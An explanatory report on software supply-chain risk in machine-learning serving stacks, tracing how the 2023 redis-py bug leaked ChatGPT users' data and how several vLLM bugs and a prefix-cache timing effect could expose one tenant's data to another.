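# Software supply-chain risk in machine-learning stacks: patching, vulnerability scanning and detecting cross-tenant data access

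## What third-party code does an AI service run, and what keeps customers' data apart?

Software supply-chain risk is the risk an organisation takes on when it runs code that other people write and maintain. Services built on machine-learning models run a lot of this code. The model itself is a large file of numbers. The serving stack is all the software that takes a request to the model and returns the answer, from the web server down to the code on the graphics processor (GPU). Much of the stack is open source, and the company running it usually wrote little of it.

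Most AI services have many tenants, which are customers, users or organisations whose data a shared service must keep separate. A cross-tenant leak occurs when one tenant receives or can read another's data. In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other users' chats. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* attributes the leak to a fault in an open-source library used to connect to a cache.

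### One request, from the web server to the driver

Suppose an employee asks a company chat assistant about a contract. The question passes through roughly these layers on its way to the GPU.

| Step | Usual third-party code | What separates tenants there |
|---|---|---|
| Web server or proxy | NGINX, Envoy | A login session or API key |
| Session cache | Redis, redis-py | A record's name, and the order of replies on a connection |
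| AI gateway | LiteLLM | A key that belongs to a user or team |
| Retrieval store | pgvector, Qdrant, Milvus | An owner tag on each document |
| Inference engine | vLLM, SGLang | A request identifier |
| Numerical library | PyTorch | A memory address |
| GPU libraries | CUDA, cuDNN | A memory address |
| Container runtime and driver | containerd, NVIDIA's driver | A process or a machine |

In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) built a stack of this sort on eight rented virtual machines with one NVIDIA A100 GPU each. An NGINX gateway receives the request. Behind it, Kubernetes places programs on machines and Ray spreads a model's work over several GPUs. Two of the six layers in their scheme, the GPU toolkit and the model files, have no counterpart in an ordinary web service.

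The web server first checks whether to accept the request. vLLM, the engine in that stack, has an API-key option, but vLLM's *Security* page warns operators not to rely on it alone. The key protects only a few groups of addresses, such as those that begin with /v1. Another address on the same server, /invocations, runs the same inference without a key. The project recommends putting a proxy in front of the server that passes only requests to explicitly listed addresses.

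Next, the service has to look up which user sent the request. OpenAI kept user information in Redis, a fast data store, to avoid querying its main database for every request. Its servers connected to Redis through the redis-py library, which reuses a shared pool of connections across requests. Keeping customers' data apart at this step therefore depends on each reply reaching the request that caused it.

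An AI gateway then routes the request to one of several model providers, whose keys it holds. In LiteLLM, the best-known open-source gateway, organisations contain teams, teams contain users, and both teams and users can own "virtual keys". The virtual key authenticates the request and determines which models it may use and whose budget is charged. Organisations are a paid feature, so the team is the outermost tenant boundary in the free edition. *LLMoxie* (2026), a system for scientific software development, uses LiteLLM to route requests to commercial clouds and local vLLM servers.

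If the assistant needs the contract itself, it searches a retrieval store. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out that such a search ranks documents by relevance and takes no account of permission. If tenants share a store, the best match for one tenant's question may be another tenant's file. In their tests, searches without an access check returned other tenants' data in 98 to 100 per cent of probes. A safe search has to return only documents that pass two conditions, which they write as

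{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit},

where D is the whole collection, q the query, θ the relevance threshold and P(u, d) the policy for user u and document d. To apply it, the service tags each document with its owner on arrival and filters on the tag at search time. Their guarantee assumes that the database applies the filter faithfully, and their threat model leaves out a compromised server process. Both are questions about the third-party code underneath.

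The assembled prompt goes to the inference engine, the program that loads a model and runs many users' requests on GPUs together. As it reads a prompt, the engine stores intermediate results (keys and values) to avoid recomputing them. This KV cache derives directly from the tenant's text, and vLLM keeps it in small blocks from one common pool. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes two lookup tables over that pool. One maps a request identifier to the blocks the request is using. The other maps a hash, a fingerprint of a block's text and everything before it, to a stored block, so that a later request with the same opening can reuse it. By default, the hash includes no information about the sender. To prevent reuse between tenants, an operator has to add a "cache salt", an extra value that restricts reuse to requests with the same salt.

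Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Here is a GIFT* that keeping users' data apart depends on the first table. They used a known flaw in older versions of vLLM to replace the function that finds a request's blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, greeted the model at the same moment, both got a reply addressed to Alice.

Below the engine, PyTorch carries out the model's arithmetic and NVIDIA's CUDA libraries run it on the GPU. Both work on numbers at memory addresses, with no identifier to show whose numbers they are. Customers' data stay apart as long as every operation reads the right addresses and fills all the memory it reserves. NixOS's *vLLM GGUF Kernels* describes a vLLM flaw that broke the second condition by filling only part of a reserved area, which left older GPU contents in the rest. When a model spans several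 machines, PyTorch also carries data between them, unencrypted and with no check on who connects, so vLLM's guidance is for operators to isolate that network themselves.

The lowest software layers are the GPU driver and the container runtime, which gives a program its own isolated view of the machine. The research cluster in *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) runs version 580.126.09 of NVIDIA's driver, NVIDIA's container toolkit and containerd, with three ready-made images that pair PyTorch 2.10 with different CUDA releases. Containers and virtual machines are firm boundaries, but in a shared service they enclose the whole engine and all its tenants, so they don't separate one tenant from another. Operators can divide the hardware instead. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to do this, including Multi-Instance GPU, which splits one card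 into partitions. The obstacle is the cost of running more deployments. Arceo and Narsing calculate that N tenants using M models each need N × M deployments if they share nothing, and M if they share the models.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in tool-using AI systems, recommends that every request carry a token naming its tenant, and that the model, the retriever and the cache all check the token before they return data. The stack above uses a weaker approach. It translates the tenant's identity at nearly every step, from session to virtual key to document tag to request number to address, and each translation depends on third-party code being correct.

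### Dependencies and the notices about them

The table lists only the packages an operator would recognise. A dependency is a package that other software needs; it is direct if the operator chose it and transitive if another package brought it in. vLLM (2026) lists 69 dependencies for version 0.21.0, from PyTorch to a library for reading images. An operator who chooses vLLM therefore takes on those 69 as transitive dependencies, along with whatever they need in turn. Shi and colleagues instead counted dynamic libraries, which are files of compiled code, and found that vLLM loads 244.

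Each entry in such a list may carry a version constraint. vLLM 0.21.0 accepts any version of the text-matching package regex, but only version 2.11.0 of PyTorch. For Transformers, the library that defines many model architectures, it accepts 4.56.0 and later, except a run of releases from 5.0 to 5.5.0. Exact constraints make installations predictable, but an operator who wants a patched PyTorch must wait for a vLLM release that permits it or override the constraint at their own risk.

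Python packages mostly come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) counted 627,810 projects there and noted that anyone can publish after completing a basic registration and confirming an email address. The installer, pip, reads a package's dependency constraints, fetches the packages it needs, and repeats the process for each of those until it has a compatible set. When two packages depend on the same third package, pip must satisfy both constraints, so if one needs version 1.5 or later and the other needs 1.7 or later, pip must use 1.7 or later. The deepest dependency chain found in the study had 23 levels.

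Mahon and colleagues used these rules to measure how often packages' constraints admit dependency versions with known flaws. They call exposure guaranteed when every version of a dependency that a package's constraints allow is known to be vulnerable, so that every successful installation is vulnerable too. Exposure is potential when only some of the allowed versions are. Among 378,573 packages, they found 4,655 with guaranteed exposure and 141,044 (37 per cent) with potential exposure. The potential figure is a poor guide to what people actually run, because a fresh installation may well select a safe version, though pip leaves a vulnerable version in place in an existing installation if it satisfies the constraint. The guaranteed figure is probably too low, since the study checked only 67 vulnerabilities.

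Such flaws become public through advisories, which are notices that usually list the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. A CVE is an identifier used to catalogue a vulnerability, but one flaw can have several identifiers. For example, the vulnerability database OSV lists the same flaw in vLLM's build instructions under both *CVE-2026-54232* and *PYSEC-2026-227*. A scanner compares installed versions with records like these.

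The flaw was in vLLM's instructions for building a container, which fetched a package named flashinfer-jit-cache from a private index but also let the installer look on PyPI, where nobody had registered the name. Anyone could have registered it, uploaded a package with a suitable version number and run code with full privileges inside every image built that way. Version 0.22.1 fixed the flaw. Its severity score was 8.8 out of 10, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54232* notes that it gives an attacker no way into a service that is already running.

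### Bugs, vulnerabilities and malicious releases

Third-party code can harm a service in three ways, and they call for different responses.

A library bug can expose customers' data without an attacker. In the ChatGPT leak, a change OpenAI made to its own server accidentally triggered the library's bug, and users could see other people's data just by opening their own account pages. There may be no advisory until after the damage, because the leak can be how the maintainers learn of the bug.

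A vulnerability is a mistake that somebody can exploit. The flaw that Shi and colleagues used, CVE-2025-24357, let an attacker run code on servers with vLLM versions before 0.8.0. Operators can use the advisory to find out what to install, but attackers can also use it to find out what to look for on servers that have not been updated.

In a malicious release, the harmful code is deliberate. An attacker may claim an unused name, as just described, or take over a maintainer's account, and then publish the release through the normal channel. Updating promptly, the standard response to a vulnerability, then installs the attacker's code.

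A single incident can involve more than one category. The vLLM build fault was a vulnerability in the project's own instructions, and an attacker would have needed a malicious release to exploit it.

### A map of 13,486 packages

To study how far one flawed package might reach, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) mapped the dependencies among software packages for large language models (LLMs) in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*. They searched PyPI and NPM, the equivalent registry for JavaScript, for terms such as "GPT" and "chatbot", and found 54,393 packages. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to pick out the relevant ones from their descriptions, and people reviewed the doubtful cases, which left 13,486 packages. In a random check of 270, the sorting was correct 94.8 per cent of the time.

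The team then linked every package to those it depends on, using the latest version of each, which gave 28,704 links. About a quarter of the packages have no link to any other in the set. Of the 2,571 dependency trees, 72 per cent have fewer than five members, while the largest has 5,205. Many packages depend directly on the same few libraries: 1,891 on openai, the client library for OpenAI's models, 1,864 on the data-analysis library pandas and 1,043 on Transformers. Gateways are the largest functional group, with 3,165 packages.

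For the security analysis, Hu and colleagues gathered 7,151 vulnerability records and kept 180 after removing duplicates and irrelevant entries. They traced each one outward through the graph and counted the affected packages at every layer, starting with those directly affected in layer 1.

| Layer | Average | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
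| 4 | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

The study's headline averages, 142.1 and 237.8, are a little misleading on their own. At the second layer the median is 5, so at least half of the vulnerabilities counted there affected five packages or fewer, and a small number with very wide reach pulled the average up. The maximum at that layer, 1,043, happens to equal the number of packages that depend directly on Transformers. One flaw in that library, CVE-2023-6730, reached 1,336 packages over all layers. The medians also rise with depth as far as the fourth layer, which suggests that the deeper rows include only the vulnerabilities that got that far. The figures do support the conclusion that reach depends heavily on which package has the flaw, ranging from a handful of other packages in most cases to over a thousand for a hub.

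In this graph, an "affected" package is one that depends, directly or indirectly, on a vulnerable package. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a vulnerability causes harm only if the downstream program calls the faulty function, and their links cannot show whether it does. In *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) traced calls for ten vulnerabilities across the 100,000 most popular Python packages and found 312 whose code could reach a vulnerable function through their dependencies.

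The same work shows that a graph drawn from declared dependencies can also err in the other direction, by leaving out code that packages contain. Some Python packages carry copies of compiled libraries, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, inside their own files. No dependency list includes these copies, so the graph misses all of them. Only 1,878 of the 100,000 packages, about 2 per cent, contain such copies, but through transitive dependencies the copies affect 28 per cent of PyPI.

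It also leaves out much of the software that the contract question passed through. NGINX, the container runtime and the GPU driver do not normally come from PyPI or NPM. Hu and colleagues also set out to exclude general-purpose tools, which include redis-py, although pandas got through.

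## How did a Redis client library show ChatGPT users other people's data?

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on Monday, 20 March 2023, because a bug let some users see the titles of other people's chats in their own chat history. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in a stranger's history if both people were active at around the same time. OpenAI restored the service and later all but a few hours of the chat history. It then found that the same bug might have exposed payment details.

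Between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, a subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who opened "Manage my subscription" might have seen another active subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. During the same hours, some subscription confirmation emails went to the wrong people and showed another customer's card type and last four digits. Full card numbers never appeared.

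OpenAI said the bug might have made payment details visible for 1.2 per cent of the Plus subscribers who were active in those nine hours. That percentage excludes inactive accounts, but a reader commenting on flyingpenguin's *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation* took it to mean that the other 99 per cent of Plus accounts were safe because they were inactive. The same reader wanted a number of people instead of a percentage, which seems fair, since OpenAI did not say how many subscribers were active. OpenAI did say it believed the number of users whose data actually reached somebody else was "extremely low".

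### How the replies slipped by one

OpenAI's servers used asyncio, which lets one Python program handle many requests by switching between them while they wait. To look up a user in Redis, a server borrowed a connection from a shared pool, sent a request, read the reply and returned the connection. OpenAI describes the connection as two queues, one for requests and one for replies. An ordinary Redis reply doesn't identify the request it answers, so redis-py treated the next reply on the connection as the answer to the request it had just sent.

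This goes wrong if the server cancels a request after sending it but before reading the reply, for instance because of a timeout. Redis replies anyway, and the connection returns to the pool with the reply unread. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla open their account pages one after another, and the server happens to use the same connection for all three.

| Request | Record requested | Reply already waiting | Reply the server reads |
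|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's (cancelled after sending) | Ana's | None | None |
| Ben's | Ben's | Ana's | Ana's |
| Carla's | Carla's | Ben's | Ben's |

Ben gets Ana's record, Carla gets Ben's, and whoever uses the connection next gets Carla's. The connection stays one reply behind until something closes it.

*Off by 1*, by the GitHub user drago-balto (2023), includes a short script that reproduces the effect. The script stores the text "foo" under the name foo and "bar" under the name bar. It then asks for foo and cancels the request a millisecond later. When it next asks for bar, it receives "foo". It then sends a ping, a test message to which Redis should answer "PONG", but reads "bar", the reply to the previous request, so the library reports that the ping failed. When the script asks for foo again, it receives "PONG".

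According to OpenAI, a mix-up like this usually ended in a server error, and the user had to try again. This happened because redis-py converts each reply into the type of data that the command should return. ikonst (2022), in *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection*, gives an example in which the library expected the text "OK", confirming that Redis had stored a value, but read a number left over from an earlier command and crashed when it tried to process the number as text. jajce (2023), another GitHub user, described the reverse case, in which a leftover PONG arrived where the library expected a number.

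If the leftover reply has the expected type, the conversion succeeds. Ana's account record has the same form as Ben's, so Ben's page loads normally but shows Ana's details. The conversion stopped most mix-ups, but only by accident, because it wasn't designed to keep users' data separate.

At 1 a.m. on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that inadvertently caused a spike in cancelled requests. Each connection then had a small probability of returning bad data. The change made an existing fault much more frequent. This fits OpenAI's remark that some emails and account pages might have shown the wrong data before that date, although it had not confirmed any such case.

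### Bug reports before the leak

At least four developers had described the fault on redis-py's public issue tracker before the leak. In the earliest report, dated 10 December 2022, ikonst traced the problem to a recent change in the library. Redis-py had closed a connection whenever anything interrupted the reading of a reply, until a contributor, kristjanvalur, limited this rule to ordinary errors. Python puts cancellations and some time-outs in a separate class, so after the change they left the connection open with its reply unread. According to ikonst, the problem had already come back twice, in versions 3.0 and 4.2.

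The report set off a long argument about which part of the library should discard a damaged connection. kristjanvalur argued that the connection code should not do this, because some programs can safely resume reading after a time-out. kristjanvalur wanted the code that manages the pool to drop unusable connections instead, since it can take into account how it uses each one. Another developer, Chronial, replied that a connection out of step with the server is useless to everyone, and that only the connection code can detect when this has happened. ikonst added that an application could not discard the bad connection either, because it has no access to individual connections and cannot identify the bad one.

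ikonst also considered keeping the connection open, by counting the unread replies and skipping them. This fails if the interruption comes while a command is still going out. If only the first three letters of "EXISTS foo" have left and the next command is "GET bar", Redis receives "EXIGET bar". Opening a new connection is cheap, so closing the old one is the safer choice. kristjanvalur came round to this and proposed to restore the old rule, with an option for programs that need to keep reading. The commits in that proposal, *Revert #2104, provide way to disable disconnects in read_response()* (2023), date from 5 January, but a change of this kind only reached users in May.

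The asynchronous client, the version OpenAI used, also drew bug reports. On 7 February, merunes-goldman (2023), in *Aioredis cancellation of blocking operations stucks next operations*, cancelled a command that was waiting up to ten seconds for new data. The next, unrelated command took nine seconds, apparently because it was stuck behind the cancelled one. On 9 March, jajce submitted a fix, with a test, for replies "mixed up between commands". The maintainers closed it unmerged in July because a different fix had made it unnecessary.

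drago-balto's script came on 17 March, three days before the leak, with a suggestion to close the connection whenever a program cancels a request. None of the four reports mentions one user seeing another's data. Nobody had issued an advisory at that point, so a vulnerability scanner would have had nothing to match.

### Two fixes and two CVEs

OpenAI sent the Redis maintainers a patch after identifying the bug. The dates below come from Redis' *Releases*, the library's public release list.

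| redis-py versions | Date in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3.6, 4.4.3, 4.5.3 | 22 March | Protected batches of commands only |
| 4.4.4, 4.5.4 | 29 March | Extended the fix to single commands |
| 4.5.5 | 8 May | Reworked how the library closes interrupted connections |

The first fix covered pipelines, which are batches of commands sent together, but a cancelled single command could still leave its reply behind. drago-balto pointed this out by 24 March and opened a second report the next day, *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open* (2023).

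The original script needed a distant Redis server so that replies were slow enough to interrupt. The new script ran on a single machine and used a relay to delay data by 0.1 seconds in each direction. It cancelled the request after 0.05 seconds, before the command had reached the server. With version 4.5.3 of the library, the script opened one connection and received the same wrong replies as before. Version 4.5.4 dropped the connection after the cancellation and opened another, and every reply was correct.

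These tests contradict OpenAI's statement that the bug appeared only in the asynchronous client for Redis Cluster, a set-up that spreads data over several Redis servers, and that it "has now been fixed". Both of drago-balto's scripts used the ordinary client with a single server. OpenAI may have been describing only the part of the library that its own servers used, but for other users of redis-py, the statement was wrong about which programs were at risk and premature about the fix.

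The two CVE records, both published on 26 March, are divided the same way. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, the first record was a response to reports about ChatGPT, and the first fix changed only pipeline operations. The second, CVE-2023-28859, covers the remaining cases, and OSV's *PYSEC-2023-46* (2023) attributes it to the incomplete fix.

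The severity ratings range from low to high. INCIBE lists the first CVE at 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. NIST's *CVE-2023-28859 Detail* gives the second 6.5, or medium, while the GitHub advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-8fww-64cx-x8p5* (2023) rates it high. These scores rate what an attacker could achieve, and an attacker has little control over whose reply turns up. That may partly explain the low score for a flaw behind a leak of payment details.

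The 4.3 series was the last to support Python 3.6. The maintainers said they would extend the second fix to it, but the release list up to 28 May shows no such version, and NIST counts the whole series as vulnerable. But when drago-balto ran the test with Python 3.6 and versions 4.3.4 to 4.3.6, all the replies were correct, because the code still closed the connection after any interruption. drago-balto and the maintainers agreed that one successful test was not enough to call the series safe.

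### Who was responsible?

OpenAI begins its account by attributing the leak to a bug in an open-source library, and there is a good case for this. OpenAI's servers requested the right record and redis-py returned the wrong one. Cancelling a request is normal in asyncio, and a library written for asyncio should handle it. The maintainers also had several descriptions of the problem and at least two proposed fixes before the leak. kristjanvalur acknowledged in December that better tests would probably have caught the faulty change when it was made.

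A criticism of OpenAI is that its application displayed data from the cache without checking that it belonged to the user who requested it. The company's own remedies support this criticism, since besides testing the library fix, it added checks that cached data matches the requesting user. OpenAI also searched its logs to confirm that messages were available only to the right people, and combined several data sources to identify the users to notify. It improved its logging so that it could detect the fault and confirm that it had stopped, and enlarged its Redis cluster to reduce connection errors under extreme load.

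Some developers also questioned how much OpenAI could expect from redis-py, which is free software under the MIT licence and comes without a warranty. In the discussion under drago-balto's first report, one wondered how much OpenAI was paying towards the library's maintenance. OpenAI did contribute the patch, and publicly thanked the maintainers for their quick response.

The library fault misdirected replies, but OpenAI was better placed to keep them off people's screens. Its application had information about which ChatGPT user owned each record, whereas a Redis client handles only keys and values. If Ana's record had contained her user number, the server could have compared it with Ben's and shown him an error page. That check would fail if the server also relied on the cache to identify who was asking and received the wrong reply.

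### The same fault at Lyft

The fault also caused trouble outside AI, on the servers of Lyft's bicycle and scooter business, where ikonst had found it. Each web request there had a deadline, which could interrupt the request after the server had sent a command to Redis but before it had read the reply.

Each server took perhaps a day to go wrong, and then only one connection in its pool was affected, so the server still worked some of the time. Colleagues often just shut down the faulty server and moved on. Eventually ikonst investigated, pinned the library below version 4.4 and added a test to stop anyone from upgrading it unknowingly.

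This is one engineer's recollection, posted in July 2023, and it does not mention customers seeing each other's data. Lyft's engineers never wrote a post-mortem. The error in the original report is a failed command, which was also the more common outcome at OpenAI. But the recollection shows that the fault could persist for some time in a large commercial service while looking like an unreliable server.

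## How can an inference engine give one customer another customer's data?

The ChatGPT leak came from a mix-up in ordinary web-server code. A similar mix-up can happen on the GPU, inside the inference engine, which runs many customers' requests together because serving one at a time would waste most of an expensive GPU's capacity. vLLM has had bugs that made it read from the wrong address, use memory without clearing it, or confuse two cache entries. Even without such bugs, an engine's response time can reveal that another tenant has sent the same text.

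### Batches and block tables

In each step, an inference engine picks a set of requests, runs the model once over all of them and releases the results. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) found this design in all ten mainstream schedulers it examined. A request that is already producing an answer adds one token (a word or part of a word) to each step. A new request adds its whole prompt, or as much of it as fits. By default, vLLM allows between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens per step, depending on memory.

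On the GPU, the batch is one large table of numbers with a row for each token. If Ana's prompt has 300 tokens and Ben's has 200, Ana's tokens might fill rows 0 to 299 and Ben's rows 300 to 499. The table doesn't record which customer each row belongs to. The engine keeps that record separately, and the GPU code has to put each result in the right row.

The model also needs to look back at earlier tokens of the same request, which it finds in the KV cache. Each block of vLLM's cache holds 16 tokens, and a request's blocks can lie anywhere in the common pool. A block table records where they are. Each active request has a row in the table, and each entry in the row is the number of a block in memory. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026), in *BlockJack*, write the lookup for the token at position p of request u as

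b = T_u[⌊p / B⌋] and (k_p, v_p) = (K_b[p mod B], V_b[p mod B]),

where B is the block size, T_u is the request's row in the table, and K_b and V_b are the keys and values in block b.

Suppose Ana's row contains the numbers 7, 2 and 9. Her token at position 20 falls in her second group of 16, so the engine reads slot 4 of block 2. If the 2 changed to a 5, and block 5 belonged to Ben, the model would continue Ana's conversation from Ben's text. The formula includes no check that the block and the request belong to the same customer. Shi and colleagues exploited the same missing check in their demonstration with Alice and Bob.

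### A row number too large for 32 bits

CVE-2026-73558 is a fault in how vLLM located a token's row in the batch. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73558 Detail* (2026), a request could receive "a partial or complete copy of another user's inference result".

The faulty function carries out one step inside each layer of many models. For every token, it takes a row of 2d numbers, where d depends on the model. It applies a simple function to the first d numbers and multiplies the results by the remaining d numbers. It found the start of each token's row by computing `blockIdx.x * 2 * d`, which is the row number times the row length.

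The row number is an unsigned 32-bit integer and d is a signed one, according to dparikh79, in *[Bug] Fix integer overflow in activation_kernels.cu pointer arithmetic*, a fix proposed on 17 May 2026. In C++ their product is unsigned, so it wraps around to zero after 4,294,967,295.

In the original bug report d was 14,336, so a row held 28,672 numbers. The table counts rows from zero.

| Row | Correct start | Start after 32-bit arithmetic | Row where reading begins |
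|---|---|---|---|
| 149,796 | 4,294,950,912 | 4,294,950,912 | 149,796 |
| 149,797 | 4,294,979,584 | 12,288 | 0 |
| 149,909 | 4,298,190,848 | 3,223,552 | 112 |

The reporter's batch had 19 inputs of 7,890 tokens each, which makes about 149,910 rows. On these figures, the function read the data for the last 113 rows from the start of the batch, so the end of the nineteenth input used data from the first. The engine reported no error, and the function still wrote its results to the correct rows because an output row is half as long and its address fitted into 32 bits.

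dparikh79 put the start of the trouble much earlier, at about row 74,955, where the product passes the limit for signed integers. That doesn't fit the types in the same proposal, under which those addresses are still correct. The bug report fits the higher figure, since its batch exceeded that figure by only about a hundred rows.

The misread numbers can be an exact copy of one row or a mix of two. With d = 14,336, the wrong address is partway through row 0, so the function combines mismatched pieces of rows 0 and 1. With d = 16,384, the row length divides 2³² exactly, so row 131,072 would read the same numbers as row 0. This may be why NVD's description allows for both partial and complete copies.

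An ordinary chat service was probably safe. vLLM's largest default limit, 16,384 tokens per step, is about a ninth of the rows needed for this model, so an operator would have had to raise the limit a great deal, for instance to process long documents in bulk. The reporter was running e5-v, a model that turns text and images into vectors for search.

dparikh79's remedy was to convert the row number to a 64-bit integer before multiplying, as another function in the same file already did. dparikh79 had no GPU large enough to reproduce the failure, and found the same pattern in other files, including the code for layer normalisation, which the proposal left for later. The fix that shipped in version 0.27.0 came from molly-ting, the user who had reported the bug and who appears among the first-time contributors in vLLM's release notes. All earlier versions count as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558*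 (2026) goes back as far as 0.1.0, but only because nobody has identified the change that introduced the fault.

No known attack has used the flaw, but the evidence is limited. CVE Program's *vLLM* (2026) includes a rating by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that a proof of concept exists, which is one level below active exploitation. CISA made that assessment on 13 August, 32 minutes after the record appeared, so it cannot cover anything later. A swap could also happen without an attacker, as it did with redis-py.

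### Memory that still holds old data

An inference engine can also read somebody else's data from a correct address if the memory there still has its old contents. One example is CVE-2026-53923, the partly filled buffer that NixOS described. It affects models in GGUF, a file format that stores model weights in compressed form.

According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026), vLLM reserves a GPU memory buffer for the expanded weights with torch::empty, a PyTorch function that saves time by not clearing the memory. vLLM then passes the number of entries as a 64-bit integer to the code that fills the buffer, but that code keeps only the lowest 32 bits. OSV's example is a matrix of 65,536 by 65,536, which has 4,294,967,296 entries. The lowest 32 bits of that number are all zero, so the count arrives as 0 and the whole buffer keeps its old contents. With one more column, the count would arrive as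 65,536, and the code would fill only a tiny part of the buffer.

Four functions had this fault, but a fifth did not, because it used torch::zeros, which clears the memory. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must publish a model file with oversized dimensions and wait for an operator to load it. Leftover data from other users' requests can then enter the model's calculations.

OSV classifies this as a breach of confidentiality, but gives no example of anyone receiving readable text. In one of the four functions, the leftover numbers would replace model weights. That would more likely ruin the answers than reproduce another user's prompt, although some information could still survive.

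Versions 0.5.5 to 0.23.0 contain the fault. The fix widens the count to 64 bits. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) lists 0.23.1rc0, a release candidate, as the first fixed version. GitLab's advisory database initially listed no solution. Neither OSV nor CERT.hr mentions an attack.

CVE-2026-7141 is about uncleared blocks in the KV cache, and it is not certain that the vulnerability exists. In April, Zyz3366 (2026) reported in *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource* that vLLM reuses blocks from one request for the next without zeroing them. According to the report, one user's conversation could affect another user's answer or even appear in it word for word. The evidence was that the same requests gave completely different answers from run to run at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. This happened in all ten runs and required only several simultaneous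 requests. The submission contains no example of an answer with another user's text.

Old data in a block should normally do no harm, because the model gives a weight of zero to any slot the request hasn't filled. AjAnubolu (2026), in *[Bugfix] Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttention models*, pointed out that a leftover NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation) stays NaN even when multiplied by zero, and then spreads through the result. This would spoil the answer without revealing what the earlier user wrote.

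vLLM cleared recycled blocks only for models that include Mamba layers, an alternative to attention. AjAnubolu proposed clearing them for standard models too. In May a second contributor, ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org, in *[Bugfix][V1] Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttentionSpec to fix non-deterministic output*, proposed a similar change and replayed three of the recorded request sequences on the unpatched version. Two produced all the expected differences, and in the third, 6 of 15 requests gave varying answers. The contributor did not report replaying the sequences on the patched version, which would have shown whether clearing the blocks helped. Clearing the blocks reduced throughput by roughly 2 to 5 per cent with a small model on an A100.

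vLLM's maintainers had merged neither proposal by mid-June, and none of them had joined either discussion. Meanwhile NVD's *CVE-2026-7141 Detail* recommended deploying a patch. On 25 August, VulDB, the vulnerability database that issued the CVE, marked it as disputed and added that the patch had not fixed the issue. The revised record, as reproduced by GCVE (2026), quotes an unnamed third party with a harmless explanation. vLLM groups requests according to when they arrive, and groups of different shapes can use different GPU routines, which add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

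Rounding differences would account for the evidence. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows may then differ. vLLM has a setting, VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1, for users who need the same answer every time. The CVE covers versions up to 0.19.0 and has no confirmed fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still listed it as disputed in late October, and CISA again reports that a proof of concept exists. The claim that users received each other's text is unproven.

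Besides rounding, old block numbers in the block table may also cause answers to vary, according to a fix proposed to vLLM for a separate report. When a short request took over a row from a longer one, the end of the row kept the longer request's numbers, and some GPU routines used them to read the wrong blocks.

Another proposal to vLLM describes a race between two requests that the scheduler handles in the same step. The engine finds a stored block that suits request A but does not immediately reserve it. Request B can then take the block and fill it with its own data while A still holds the block's number. The proposal calls the result "token bleed between requests" and recommends reserving the block as soon as the engine finds it. This race would leak data more directly than uncleared memory does, because A would read B's complete, valid data.

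### Two images with one cache key

vLLM keeps blocks after a request ends and finds them again by their hashes, or keys, when a later prompt has the same opening. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the rule for these keys as

h₀ = H(tokens 0 to B − 1) and h_j = H(h_{j−1}, tokens jB to (j + 1)B − 1),

where H is the hash function. Each key includes the one before it. If Ana's and Ben's prompts both begin with the same 160 tokens, Ben's request can reuse ten of Ana's blocks. His answer is the same as if the engine had computed the blocks again, because the same tokens produce the same keys and values. This is safe only if different inputs have different hashes.

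CVE-2025-46722 broke that condition for images. As Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* (2026) explains, vLLM hashed an image's pixels but left out its width, height and colour mode. Images of different shapes had the same hash if they had the same pixels in the same order, as two plain white rectangles of 30 by 100 and 100 by 30 pixels would. The engine could then answer a question about one image with stored results for the other.

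Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-46722* lists versions from 0.7.0 up to, but not including, 0.9.0 as affected, and 0.9.0 contains the fix. Cybersecurity Help reports no attacks. A wrong answer is a more realistic harm than a privacy breach. The risk to privacy seems small because two different photographs will almost never have the same pixels in the same order, and anyone who constructs a matching image must already have the original's pixels.

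An earlier flaw let attackers deliberately create collisions between text prompts. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) describes how vLLM relied on Python's built-in hash function, whose collisions are predictable in Python 3.12. An attacker could construct a prompt whose stored blocks vLLM would later reuse for a different prompt, interfering with the answer. Hash functions that resist deliberate collisions prevent this. Since version 0.27.0, vLLM has also let operators choose the hash algorithm for images and other media.

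### What a fast answer reveals

Even a cache with perfect keys can leak information between tenants who share it, because they can measure the time it saves. Addagada sent a prompt with a shared opening of 2,119 tokens to vLLM 0.26.0 on an A100. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the engine had to process the opening and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was already in the cache. A tenant who gets a fast answer can therefore infer that somebody else recently sent the same text.

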